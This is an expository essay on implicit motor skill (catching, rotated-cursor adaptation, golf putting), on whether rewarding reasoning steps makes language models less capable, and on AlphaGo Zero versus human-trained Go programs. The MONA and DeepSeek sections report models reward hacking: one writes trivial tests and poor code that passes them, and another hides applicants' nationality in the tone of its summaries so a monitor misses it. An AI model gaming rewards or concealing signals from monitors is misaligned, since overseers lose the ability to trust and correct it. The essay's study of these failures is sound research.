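When a ball comes straight towards a fielder, they can use the angle of their gaze above the horizontal to decide whether to run forwards or backwards. If the ball is going to land in front of them, the angle rises and then falls. If it is going over their head, the angle rises faster and faster. If it is going to reach them at eye level, the angle keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

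The fielder's gaze keeps rising while the ball is falling because the ball is also getting closer. Without air resistance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees to a fielder 20 metres away is 5 metres above eye level at the halfway point, and the fielder looks up at about 27 degrees. When the ball is 2 metres away, it has dropped to 1.8 metres above eye level, but the fielder now looks up at 42 degrees.

Films of people catching suggest that they run at a speed that keeps the angle of their gaze to the ball rising at a decreasing rate. A fielder who is running forwards speeds up if the angle starts to fall, and slows down if it starts to rise faster. The fielder reaches the ball without having to predict where it will land.

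Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who thought they were better than average at ball games how they would know which way to move. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze. He tried to work out the answer on the spot and was wrong about how people use the angle. Some of the others credited experience but couldn't say what it had taught them. The rest said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight, and would run forwards if it was nearer the thrower and backwards if it was nearer them. They can't be doing this, because fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches that point.

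These people may not have thought about their gaze, so the researchers explained the angle to 24 students and asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. The students did well on four of them, but for a ball caught at eye level they averaged only 28 per cent. Most thought that their gaze would go up and then down, but anyone who ran that way would never catch the ball. They were as confident about this answer as about the others, and skilled players did no better than people who rarely played.

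In the last experiment, nine students caught balls while concentrating on their gaze, and after each throw they picked one of seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. The researchers compared these answers with film of the catch each student had made closest to eye level. The angle of gaze had kept rising in every case, but only one student chose that description. Six said it had risen and then stayed constant, a fairly small mistake, since the rise does slow down. The other two said it had dropped dramatically at the last moment.

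Reed and colleagues suspect that even the correct answers about other throws came from a mistaken theory. Someone who pictures the throw from the side and assumes that the gaze rises and falls with the ball will be right about a ball that lands short. A correct answer alone therefore does not show that people have access to the knowledge they use.

One objection is that people may be controlling some other quantity, which they could have reported if asked. Reed and colleagues reply that any such quantity would have to change in step with the angle of gaze, so people who knew about it could easily work out what their gaze does. The physics student's failure suggests that working this out isn't so easy. But the objection doesn't show that the people who said they watched for the highest point were right.

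The researchers think the catching rule exists only in the strengths of connections between brain cells, which would explain why people can't recite it. They describe an artificial neural network that McLeod and Maass bred to catch simulated balls by repeatedly keeping and recombining the versions that got closest to the ball. After about 50 rounds, the network used the same strategy as people, although nobody had given it the rule.

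### When a correct rule stops matching the movement

Nobody teaches children the gaze rule, so it may not be surprising that adults can't state it. *Visuomotor rotation*, the rotated-cursor task described earlier, lets researchers test what happens when people do know a correct rule. If the rotation is 45 degrees anticlockwise, moving the hand straight up sends the cursor up and to the left, so the hand has to move 45 degrees clockwise of the target for the cursor to hit it.

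People gradually adapt to the rotation, partly without realising it. When the researcher turns the rotation off and tells them to aim straight at the target, they miss in the opposite direction for a while. This *aftereffect* is the usual sign of implicit learning.

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, told participants to counter the rotation by aiming at the next target clockwise. The eight targets were 45 degrees apart in a circle, so this would cancel the rotation exactly. Participants first made two attempts without this advice and missed by about 45 degrees. Once they had it, their errors immediately fell almost to zero. But as they kept practising, the cursor drifted from the target they were trying to hit towards the one they were aiming at.

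The researchers propose that the brain predicts where a hand movement will send the cursor, and adjusts later movements if the prediction is wrong. Participants aimed at the neighbouring target, so their brains expected the cursor to go there. Each time it hit the intended target instead, the prediction was off by 45 degrees, and the hand shifted a little farther clockwise to reduce the mismatch. If this shift reaches 15 degrees, someone still aiming 45 degrees clockwise moves their hand 60 degrees clockwise, and the cursor misses the intended target by 15 degrees.

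When participants stopped using the strategy and aimed straight at the target, with the rotation still on, they missed by an average of 19 degrees instead of 45, so they had learned to compensate for part of the rotation. In interviews afterwards, they described their frustration at getting worse and had no idea that their movements had been adapting to the neighbouring target. When the same people aimed at the neighbouring target with no rotation, they could stop doing so within one movement and had no aftereffect, so the aftereffects of the rotation did not come from a habit of aiming to one side.

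The errors vanished when people began to follow the rule, so it clearly caused their early success. At first, it also described their movements accurately. Later, they were still following it, but their hands moved in a different direction. If a coach had asked where they were aiming, their honest answer would have given the wrong direction for the hand.

Later findings suggest that Mazzoni and Krakauer went too far in concluding that implicit adaptation overrides an explicit strategy and is independent of it. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) gave participants longer to practise, and the participants eventually changed their strategy to offset the drift. The drift was also much smaller when the researchers removed the visual markers that participants had used for aiming.

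The two kinds of learning also seem to compete. According to *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, errors in hitting the target drive both, so a strategy that removes the error leaves less for implicit learning to correct. This might help explain why Mazzoni and Krakauer found that people with a strategy showed less implicit learning by the end of training than people without one, although the two groups learned at similar rates at first. But errors in hitting the target can't be the only cause of implicit learning, because the drift began when the strategy had almost eliminated those errors.

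### How much work do stated rules do?

In later experiments, researchers asked people before each movement where they would aim. They subtracted the stated aim from the direction the hand moved and treated the remainder as implicit learning. If someone aims 30 degrees clockwise and their hand moves 45 degrees clockwise, the implicit part is 15 degrees. This method assumes that people report their aims accurately and that aim and implicit learning add together to determine the hand's direction.

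Aftereffects provide a check that doesn't depend on what people say. Tsay and colleagues report that people who have fully adapted to a 45-degree rotation typically have aftereffects of only 15 to 25 degrees. They can switch off the rest of the correction by deciding to aim straight, which suggests it came from a strategy. Strategies matter even more when the cursor's movements are mirror-reversed.

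Mirror drawing was once the standard evidence that motor learning does not require conscious knowledge. A patient known as H.M., who could not form lasting conscious memories after brain surgery, improved at it over several sessions without remembering having done it before. Tsay and colleagues point out that he may still have used explicit strategies within each session.

People who see only the results of their movements also seem to make up rules of their own, like the uninstructed golfers in Masters's experiment. In one experiment, participants learned only whether each movement had hit or missed a hidden zone, which the researchers gradually moved. They followed the zone successfully, but most of the change in their movements disappeared when the researchers told them to stop using any strategy. Other experiments found that a second task severely disrupts this kind of learning.

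Tsay and colleagues divide motor learning into three processes. *Reasoning* is working out how actions lead to results, *refinement* is adjusting a movement until it works well, and *retrieval* is recognising a situation and recalling what to do in it. A golfer on an unusually fast green might reason that the ball needs a softer stroke, refine the force over several putts, and retrieve that stroke the next time they play there.

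People may be able to report only part of this. A cyclist may know that they lean into a turn but be unable to explain why leaning works. Tsay and colleagues add that once a strategy is fully stored in long-term memory, people may lose the ability to state it or control it deliberately. An expert's inability to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that they never used one.

### Equal scores from different rules

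The practice task can affect which rule people adopt. Ding, Niyogi and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis testing governs strategic motor learning*, ran two experiments with 560 people in total. They rotated the cursor by 60 degrees without explaining the change, and showed the cursor only after a one-second delay, which suppresses implicit adaptation. In the first experiment, some people practised with two targets close together and others with two far apart.

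When the targets are close together, more than one rule works. If both are near the top of the screen, aiming 60 degrees clockwise means aiming to the right, so "turn clockwise" and "go right" both succeed. At the bottom of the screen, clockwise means left, so anyone who has learned to go right will miss badly.

The people with close targets learned faster. Early on, they turned their movements by an average of 43 degrees, and the other group by 29. By the end, both groups had almost reached 60 degrees. Late in training, at a test target in a new place where people got no feedback, the close-target group turned by an average of only 10 degrees and the other group by 43. The 10-degree average is misleading about individuals, because it combines many movements in the right direction with many in roughly the opposite one.

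The test target had also been farther from the close targets than from the widely spaced ones, which could have made it harder. The second experiment used equal distances, and the differences were smaller but in the same direction, so distance doesn't explain all of the effect.

Average scores improved smoothly in both experiments, but individuals tried very different directions and then found the solution abruptly. Their errors clustered around a few alternatives, such as the mirror image of the right direction. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that people test hypotheses rather than explore at random and reduce their errors gradually. But the delayed feedback made deliberate strategies more likely, so the experiments can't show how much people rely on them in ordinary movement.

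*Training Context Determines Implicit and Explicit Contributions to Motor Adaptation*, a conference abstract, reports a related result from two groups that practised with different targets. The groups learned equally quickly and fully, but one relied more on explicit strategy. That group did better at a new distance, while the other did better at new angles. In both studies, a supervisor who looked only at final scores on the practised targets would have missed the difference.

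### Can describing a skill damage it?

Asking people to describe a skill might also change it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson (2008) had 80 golfers practise an unfamiliar putt until they made three good ones in a row. Half then spent five minutes writing down everything they could remember about how they had done it, while the others rated words unrelated to golf. All of them then tried to make three good putts in a row again.

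Among the more skilled golfers, who were intermediate players, those who had described the putt needed twice as many attempts as those who hadn't. Describing it had no measurable effect on the less skilled golfers. This differs from reinvestment because the golfers wrote their descriptions before they putted again, and nobody asked them to think about technique during the stroke.

A moderate loss of accuracy is enough to double the number of attempts. A golfer who sinks 60 per cent of putts needs about nine attempts on average to make three in a row, while one who sinks 45 per cent needs about 18. The number of attempts also varies greatly by chance, and there were only 20 golfers in each combination of skill and task.

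Flegal and Anderson compare the result to *verbal overshadowing*, in which putting a memory into words makes it harder to use. In the original experiment, people who described a bank robber's face were worse at recognising it later. Flegal and Anderson suggest that recalling facts about a skill may temporarily interfere with the memory that controls it, or that golfers may keep attending to what they have just described.

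The effect has not held up well since. Rhoads (2019), in *Distinguishing the effects of verbalizing a skill on performance and learning*, found that describing a movement made no difference to novices or skilled performers, immediately or on a delayed test. Rhoads suggests that the participants may have known too few explicit facts about the skill for the effect to appear. That is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, which implies that people are most at risk when their skill goes well beyond what they can put into words. Rhoads also cites an experiment in which describing a putt harmed some novices, so it isn't clear who would be affected, if anyone.

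Skilled golfers also seem to think as they putt. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, golfers spoke their thoughts aloud as they played. The more skilled golfers voiced more thoughts overall than the less skilled ones, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they mentioned the mechanics of the stroke. The researchers concluded that skilled players have better ways of planning and analysing a putt.

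### Testing a stated rule

A rule that someone states may cause their movement, describe it accurately, both, or neither. Researchers can check its accuracy against an independent record, such as the film of the catchers' eyes and the ball. A rule that fits someone's movements on familiar tasks may still be wrong, because "go right" and "turn clockwise" can produce the same movements until the target is somewhere new.

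To find out whether the rule causes the movement, researchers have to intervene. They can give people a rule, as Mazzoni and Krakauer did, or tell them to stop using one and see how much of the learning remains. They can also limit the time people have to prepare a movement, since deliberate strategies take time to apply. A coach who compares a golfer's explanation with a video learns only whether the explanation matches the stroke. To learn whether the golfer's rule affects the stroke, the coach would have to have the golfer follow a different rule and see whether the stroke changes.

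## Does rewarding reasoning steps make language models less capable?

Training methods are easier to compare in language models than in people, because people differ before training starts and a researcher can't erase what they have learned to try another method. Developers can train one copy of a model using feedback on its final answers and another using feedback on its reasoning steps, then give both the same test. They have made such comparisons since 2022, mostly in mathematics, where final answers are easy to check.

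### Similar scores, fewer faulty steps

Uesato and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter language model. For outcome supervision, they showed it five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on those that reached the right answer, whatever the reasoning. They then repeated the process with the improved model. For process supervision, they used prescription, training the original model to reproduce human solutions. In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and its most common answer was taken as its final answer.

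The outcome-supervised model got 23.5 per cent of the answers wrong and the process-supervised model 22.3 per cent, a difference of about 16 problems out of 1,319 that could be chance. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, human markers found a mistake in 19.8 per cent of the outcome-supervised model's and 11.4 per cent of the process-supervised model's. The markers often disagreed, but the process-supervised model had the lower rate whether they counted only solutions in which both markers found a mistake (4.8 against 7.9 per cent) or all those in which either did (18.0 against 31.7 per cent).

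The researchers also trained reward models, which they used to choose among the 96 solutions and, in some conditions, to train the solver further.

| Solver's training | Method of choosing an answer | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
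| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The last two rows come closest to testing step checking, and their results are practically equal. When these two models gave a single answer instead of choosing among 96, the step-checked model did slightly worse, with 34.4 per cent wrong compared with 31.2 per cent. But its reward model was trained on only 1,560 marked solutions. That reward model also started as a copy of the outcome reward model, so the two conditions were not fully separate.

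The outcome reward model partly learned to check steps, although its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its scores agreed with the human marks on steps 85 per cent of the time and with its own labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer and compare. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. An assistant rewarded for satisfying users, by contrast, could raise its score by manipulating them.

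### What the "negative alignment tax" measured

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels than the earlier study. The 800,000 step labels covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. Their labelling was therefore closer to pure step checking than the marking in the earlier study.

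A fixed model, the generator, wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem. A reward model ranked them, and only the top-ranked solution's final answer counted. When the process reward model ranked the solutions, the chosen answer was correct for 78.2 per cent of 500 problems from MATH. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome reward model 63.8 per cent, and a simple vote among the solutions 61.3 per cent. Both reward models chose from the same solutions. The process reward model's advantage over the outcome reward model was 18 points in calculus but only 4 in the mathematics competitions.

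The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which makes this comparison hard to interpret. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which several reward models learned from identical solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model supplied the labels. Step supervision gave better results than outcome supervision at every dataset size, partly because an answer key gives full marks to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Outcome supervision improved when the large model judged whole solutions instead, but it still did worse than step supervision.

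Lightman and colleagues think the amount of labelling explains why Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage. In the smaller experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as its labels increased.

An *alignment tax* is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics. It also describes the work as training a model by rewarding each correct step. But the researchers applied process and outcome supervision only to the reward models, and did not use reinforcement learning to improve the generator. The result is good evidence that step labels produce reward models that are better at evaluating solutions,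 but it doesn't show whether rewarding a model for its steps makes it better at solving problems. It also can't reveal lock-in, because a reward model that only picks among finished solutions can't make the generator abandon a method.

A reward model's errors also matter much less when it chooses among solutions than when it supplies the reward in training. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains nonsense that the reward model rates as perfect. If it ranks 100 solutions to each problem, such nonsense will appear in only about 1 per cent of problems. Reinforcement learning makes the nonsense more likely to recur each time it is rewarded, so a rare error can become common.

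### Why training on final answers took over

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning with no feedback on its reasoning. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the output had the required format, both of which simple rules could check. During training, the model's score on a competition for strong school mathematicians rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

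DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and gave three reasons for abandoning them. One was that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Each line of a tidy algebraic solution can be a step, but a model that reasons at length may try an idea, re-examine it and backtrack, so a wrong line may still be part of a useful attempt.

Another difficulty was judging the steps, since automatic marking may be poor and human marking doesn't scale. R1-Zero's training settings imply that it generated about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 70 times as many as Lightman and colleagues' labellers had marked.

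DeepSeek's remaining objection was *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured. Retraining the reward model to remove the flaws takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek concluded that process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions, which fits Lightman and colleagues' result, but that they helped too little in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

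These reasons are plausible, though DeepSeek published no scores from the failed attempt. Its documented case of reward hacking came from a helpfulness reward model that looked only at the final summary of each response. During training, the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. The danger therefore applies to any learned grader, and for reasoning tasks DeepSeek avoided reward models that score outcomes as well as ones that score steps. It is much harder to fake a match with an answer key. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly describes rewards for verified answers as reliable but sparse, and learned step rewards as frequent but open to gaming and possible bias.

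Adding up the step scores also encourages a model to pad its reasoning, as in the two-method example. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the risk that a model will keep producing "thinking" steps without solving the problem. *Stop Summation* (2025) uses the lowest step score instead of the sum.

### Rewards for measured progress

Step rewards derived from outcomes don't require people to grade each step. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) uses the advantage function, which measures how much each step changes the chance of success. Suppose a model has begun two solutions. The next step in the first lowers the chance of success from 55 to 50 per cent, and the next step in the second raises it from 15 to 35 per cent. A reward based on the chance of success after each step favours the first step, even though it made success less likely,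 while a reward for progress favours the second.

Rewarding each step for how much it changes the learner's own chance of success adds nothing, because standard reinforcement learning already uses these changes when it assigns credit for the final result. Setlur and colleagues therefore had another model, the *prover*, complete the solutions, and measured its chance of success instead. Good and bad steps look alike if the prover is so strong that it can succeed after almost any step, or so weak that it fails after almost any step. A useful prover is between these extremes, and can even be weaker than the learner.

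With equal computing power at test time, searching for solutions with progress rewards was more than 8 per cent more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome reward model. Earlier automatically generated step rewards had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 or 2 per cent. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent, and the learner needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples, not counting the solutions needed to train the grader. Step rewards also helped discovery here, since the trained models solved some hard problems that the original model could not solve even with a very large number of attempts.

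But these rewards don't encourage readable reasoning. Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward shouldn't measure correctness, because a trivial, repetitive or even wrong step can help a model find the answer. Their result shows that frequent feedback can be valuable, but it leaves open whether rewarding steps for human approval makes a model less capable.

A prover can also introduce its own bias. In the two-method example, suppose the prover can't complete the unfamiliar method. Its chance of success then drops after the first unfamiliar step, so that step earns a penalty. Later steps would earn the loss back, but Setlur and colleagues' training rule credits each step only with the change it causes. The learner is still rewarded for final answers, and that reward can outweigh the penalty if the weight on progress is small. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for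 Efficient RL* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a method that rewards steps likely to occur in successful attempts. A policy that earns the most from these rewards also earns the most from the original outcome reward.

Other researchers extract step scores from a grader that has seen only outcome labels. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), the score of a whole solution y is

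log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the grader assigns to the text and π_ref(y) the probability that a reference model assigns to it. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score divides into one piece for each step. After training on outcomes, the grader gained nothing from an extra set of step labels called Math-Shepherd. That sounds like evidence that step labels are unnecessary, but those labels were themselves automatic estimates of whether a solution would succeed. Human judgments might have added something.

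This approach also works when the learner is changing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method, PRIME, that keeps updating such a grader with the outcomes of the learner's latest attempts, which gives the learner less time to exploit any particular flaw. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports a small grader of this kind trained with only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong. It scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, which was higher than every specially trained process reward model in the comparison. Both results weaken DeepSeek's objection about the cost of step labels, at least where someone can check the final answers.

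### Paying a model to match the reference solution

Rewarding a model for reproducing approved steps is the kind of supervision most likely to cause lock-in. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested this on a very small model (half a billion parameters), using the same school problems as Uesato and colleagues. They rewarded one version for the share of its steps that matched a calculation in the human solution, and another for its final answer alone. After the same number of training attempts, the first version solved 63.7 per cent of the test problems and the second solved 53.8 per cent.

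Their training method helps explain how prescribing steps can raise scores. The model makes five attempts at a problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the five. If all five fail, an outcome reward gives them all zero, and the model learns nothing. This happens 77 per cent of the time on a problem the model solves in 5 per cent of attempts. Partial credit for matching the prescribed steps still separates better attempts from worse ones when all five fail.

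The ten-point gain calls for some caution. The last calculation in a school problem usually gives the answer, so the "process" reward also partly rewards the outcome. When the researchers mixed the two rewards and gave the step reward a weight of only 10 per cent, the model scored 49.3 per cent, lower than with no step reward. They suggest that the two rewards conflicted. The lower score could also be random variation between training runs, since each condition has a single score.

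Rewarding only the steps did not make the reasoning better either. In a sample of 45 problems, 22 per cent of the solutions from the model rewarded only for steps were logically well formed, compared with 40 per cent from the model rewarded only for answers. This conflicts with the abstract, which reports that steps were more valid under process supervision. The step-rewarded solutions were also longer and often contradicted themselves. A model given 90 per cent of its reward for steps and 10 per cent for the answer had the highest share of well-formed solutions, at 60 per cent.

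School arithmetic leaves little room for a method better than the human solution. The risk is easier to see in the reward that *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used to train a model on artificial logic puzzles. A wrong answer earned 0, a right answer earned 0.2, and a right answer with reasoning that matched the reference earned 1. This guards against nonsense that looks right, but it also gives less reward to a valid method that differs from the reference. In the two-method example, the familiar method would earn 0.80 on average and the better one only 0.19. The paper's test also counted a solution as correct only if its reasoning matched the reference, so a model that had found a better method would have appeared to fail.

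### Grading proofs without an answer key

DeepSeek returned to learned graders because many mathematical problems require a proof, which leaves no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the grader reads a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The grader checks the steps without needing a reference solution, but gives one score for the whole proof.

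Mathematical experts scored the first proofs, and the grader learned to predict their scores. But the grader could give a bad proof the right mark while inventing faults, which would make its criticism readable but untrue. The researchers therefore trained a second grader to check whether the alleged faults existed and justified the mark. The average quality of the criticism, as judged by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks were no less accurate.

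They then trained a model to write proofs for these marks and to assess its own work. The proof counted for 76 per cent of the reward and the self-assessment for 24 per cent, so admitting a fault earned a higher reward than claiming that a flawed proof was perfect. As the proofs improved, the researchers used more computing power to check them and trained the grader on the hard cases. In the last two rounds, automatic labelling replaced the human experts.

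The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grader. For the hardest problems, the model kept 64 candidate proofs, checked each 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect this computation as well as the training, and there is no outcome-only model trained with equal resources for comparison. Still, they show that a learned grader of reasoning can support a very capable solver, despite DeepSeek's earlier experience.

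Step rewards have also returned for agents, which use tools over many steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data-analysis agent trained with step rewards scored 78.7 per cent on DABench and 64.8 per cent on TableBench, outperforming a version trained only on outcomes. The outcome-only version stopped improving after about 200 training steps, by which time its choices had become much less varied. The version with step rewards stayed more varied and kept improving. It also became more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, while the other did not. Feedback on steps seems to have preserved exploration in this case.

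### Approval that looks ahead

All these methods assume that someone can eventually recognise a good result. If a capable agent can make a bad result look good, training on outcomes may teach it to do so. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a form of step supervision for this situation, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick now and profit from it later. Under MONA, the agent chooses each action to maximise only

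immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer considers each action worthwhile. Training never credits earlier actions with later rewards, so it gives the agent no reason to set up a trick that takes several steps. The agent can still learn to cheat within a single step, for example by making an action look more useful to the overseer than it is.

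In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too easy, and for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, under the same reward rules, it earned less total reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

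In another experiment, on loan decisions, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten version. By design, nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never mentioned nationality, but it learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively and used the tone to decide. Under MONA, it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

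The model's account was readable, but it was misleading because it hid the signal. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model gained by mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. The penalty therefore can't fully explain the hiding. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating, but some might have come from good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Their example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer asked to approve it in advance would probably have refused.

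The two-method example shows this limit. Suppose the overseer correctly gives the familiar method an 80 per cent chance of success. The unfamiliar method succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but the agent can't learn that from experience. If the overseer looks at the unfamiliar method's first step and estimates 85 per cent, the agent will take it. If the overseer estimates 70 per cent, the agent won't, even though the method is more likely to succeed. The overseer's estimates can therefore be inaccurate, as long as they rank the methods correctly.

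An overseer also doesn't need to be able to invent or carry out the better method. Judging a plan is often easier than producing one, so an agent trained this way can exceed its overseer's ability. This makes MONA less restrictive than training a model to copy human solutions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending the overseer's foresight with research teams or prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

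Trying an action and seeing what happens can improve foresight, but it also brings back the original problem. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten application. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to those signals. The more approval depends on actual results, the more the agent can discover strategies its overseer didn't foresee, including ways to cheat.

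In a small simulated world, the researchers tested intermediate settings that let the agent take account of rewards a few steps ahead. Looking further ahead tended to improve its performance but also made cheating more likely. Even when the overseer's estimates were very inaccurate, the researchers could find a setting at which the agent did the task well and didn't cheat. Such a setting may be harder to find in a realistic task, where nobody knows in advance what the cheating will look like. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

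Uesato and colleagues had already trained a model in much the same short-sighted way. Their process reward model scored 96 possible next steps, and the solver took the best one without considering later rewards. This barely raised the error rate on problems that the supervisors fully understood, with 12.9 per cent errors against 12.7 per cent for the outcome-based counterpart.

### When the cost appears

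The table sorts the main results by the kind of feedback and by whether the developers had a reliable check on final answers.

| Step supervision | Reliable check on final answers | No reliable check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps | About equal to outcome supervision (Uesato and colleagues); ten points better in a very small model (Palandye and colleagues) | No comparison |
| Step checking | Better choice among finished solutions (Lightman and colleagues); about equal when training the solver (Uesato and colleagues) | Strong proofs, but no outcome-only rival (Shao and colleagues) |
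| Steps scored by progress towards the answer | More accurate, with fewer samples (Setlur and colleagues) | Not available, because the scores come from checked answers |
| Approval of each action | No direct comparison | Lower measured reward, better actual code (Farquhar and colleagues) |

Where answers can be checked, step supervision has usually matched or beaten outcome supervision in these comparisons. The main argument for it is speed, since under Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem outcome data has no fundamental disadvantage when coverage is good. Step supervision should help most when a model rarely succeeds, and least when the model succeeds often enough to learn from its results. DeepSeek's experience suggests that at a large scale the benefit may not justify using a learned grader.

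When answers can't be checked, the highest score on a flawed measure is a poor standard for judging how much capability a model loses through step supervision. In the programming experiment, the model with the lower score wrote the better code. The capability lost is any good strategy that the supervisor would reject, and none of these experiments was designed to measure that loss. The school problems, exams and loan decisions had no known better method that a competent marker would reject. Games such as Go do have such methods, and a program's results in them are easy to score.

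## Do machines trained on human methods end up weaker than those that find their own?

DeepMind built some Go programs that learned to copy play from the huge record of human games and others that ignored it, then played them against each other.

### Go with and without human games

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and used no human games in training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the 2016 program by 100 games to 0.

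AlphaGo Zero also had a better neural network, which could explain the score even if leaving out human data made no difference. The researchers trained several network designs on the same games and found that two improvements each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning. With both improvements, a program would be about 1,200 points ahead and should win about 999 games in 1,000.

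The researchers therefore trained another network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. Both networks gave a probability for every move and a prediction of the winner. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, training tried to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the predicted result, and p(a) is the probability the network gives to move a. The sum runs over all moves, and π(a) is the target for each one. For the human-trained network, π(a) was 1 for the move the human had played and 0 for the rest. For AlphaGo Zero, the target came from its own search. The program explored 1,600 continuations before each move, and moves that it explored more often got a higher target. The human-trained network also gave much less weight to predicting the winner.

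The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network, AlphaGo Zero. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained network within a day and became much stronger, so in this comparison resemblance to professionals was a misleading guide to playing strength.

This is good evidence against copying people and stopping there. It is weaker evidence on copying people first and then practising, because the human-trained network never practised. That network also learned from amateur games. AlphaGo Zero did get feedback on every move, but the feedback came from its own estimates of who would win, much like the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues.

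The program AlphaGo Master is a closer test of the effect of starting from human games. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it trained on human games before playing against itself. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals and, according to DeepMind (2017), also beat the world number one, Ke Jie. Starting from human games therefore didn't limit it to human-level play.

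A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. Master may have been weaker because its training started with human games, but it also used human-designed board features, and the two programs may have had different amounts of training. We can't tell from the match how much each of these differences contributed to the result.

AlphaGo Zero also discovered human methods by itself. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals often play. It later switched to a variation that professionals had not known. Nothing in its training rewarded it for staying with the professionals' sequence.

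### What R1-Zero and R1 can tell us

DeepSeek skipped the usual worked examples when it trained R1-Zero because it suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, the school competition mentioned earlier. R1, which DeepSeek trained on several thousand examples before reinforcement learning, scored 79.8 per cent, a lead of only about half a problem on the 30-problem exam.

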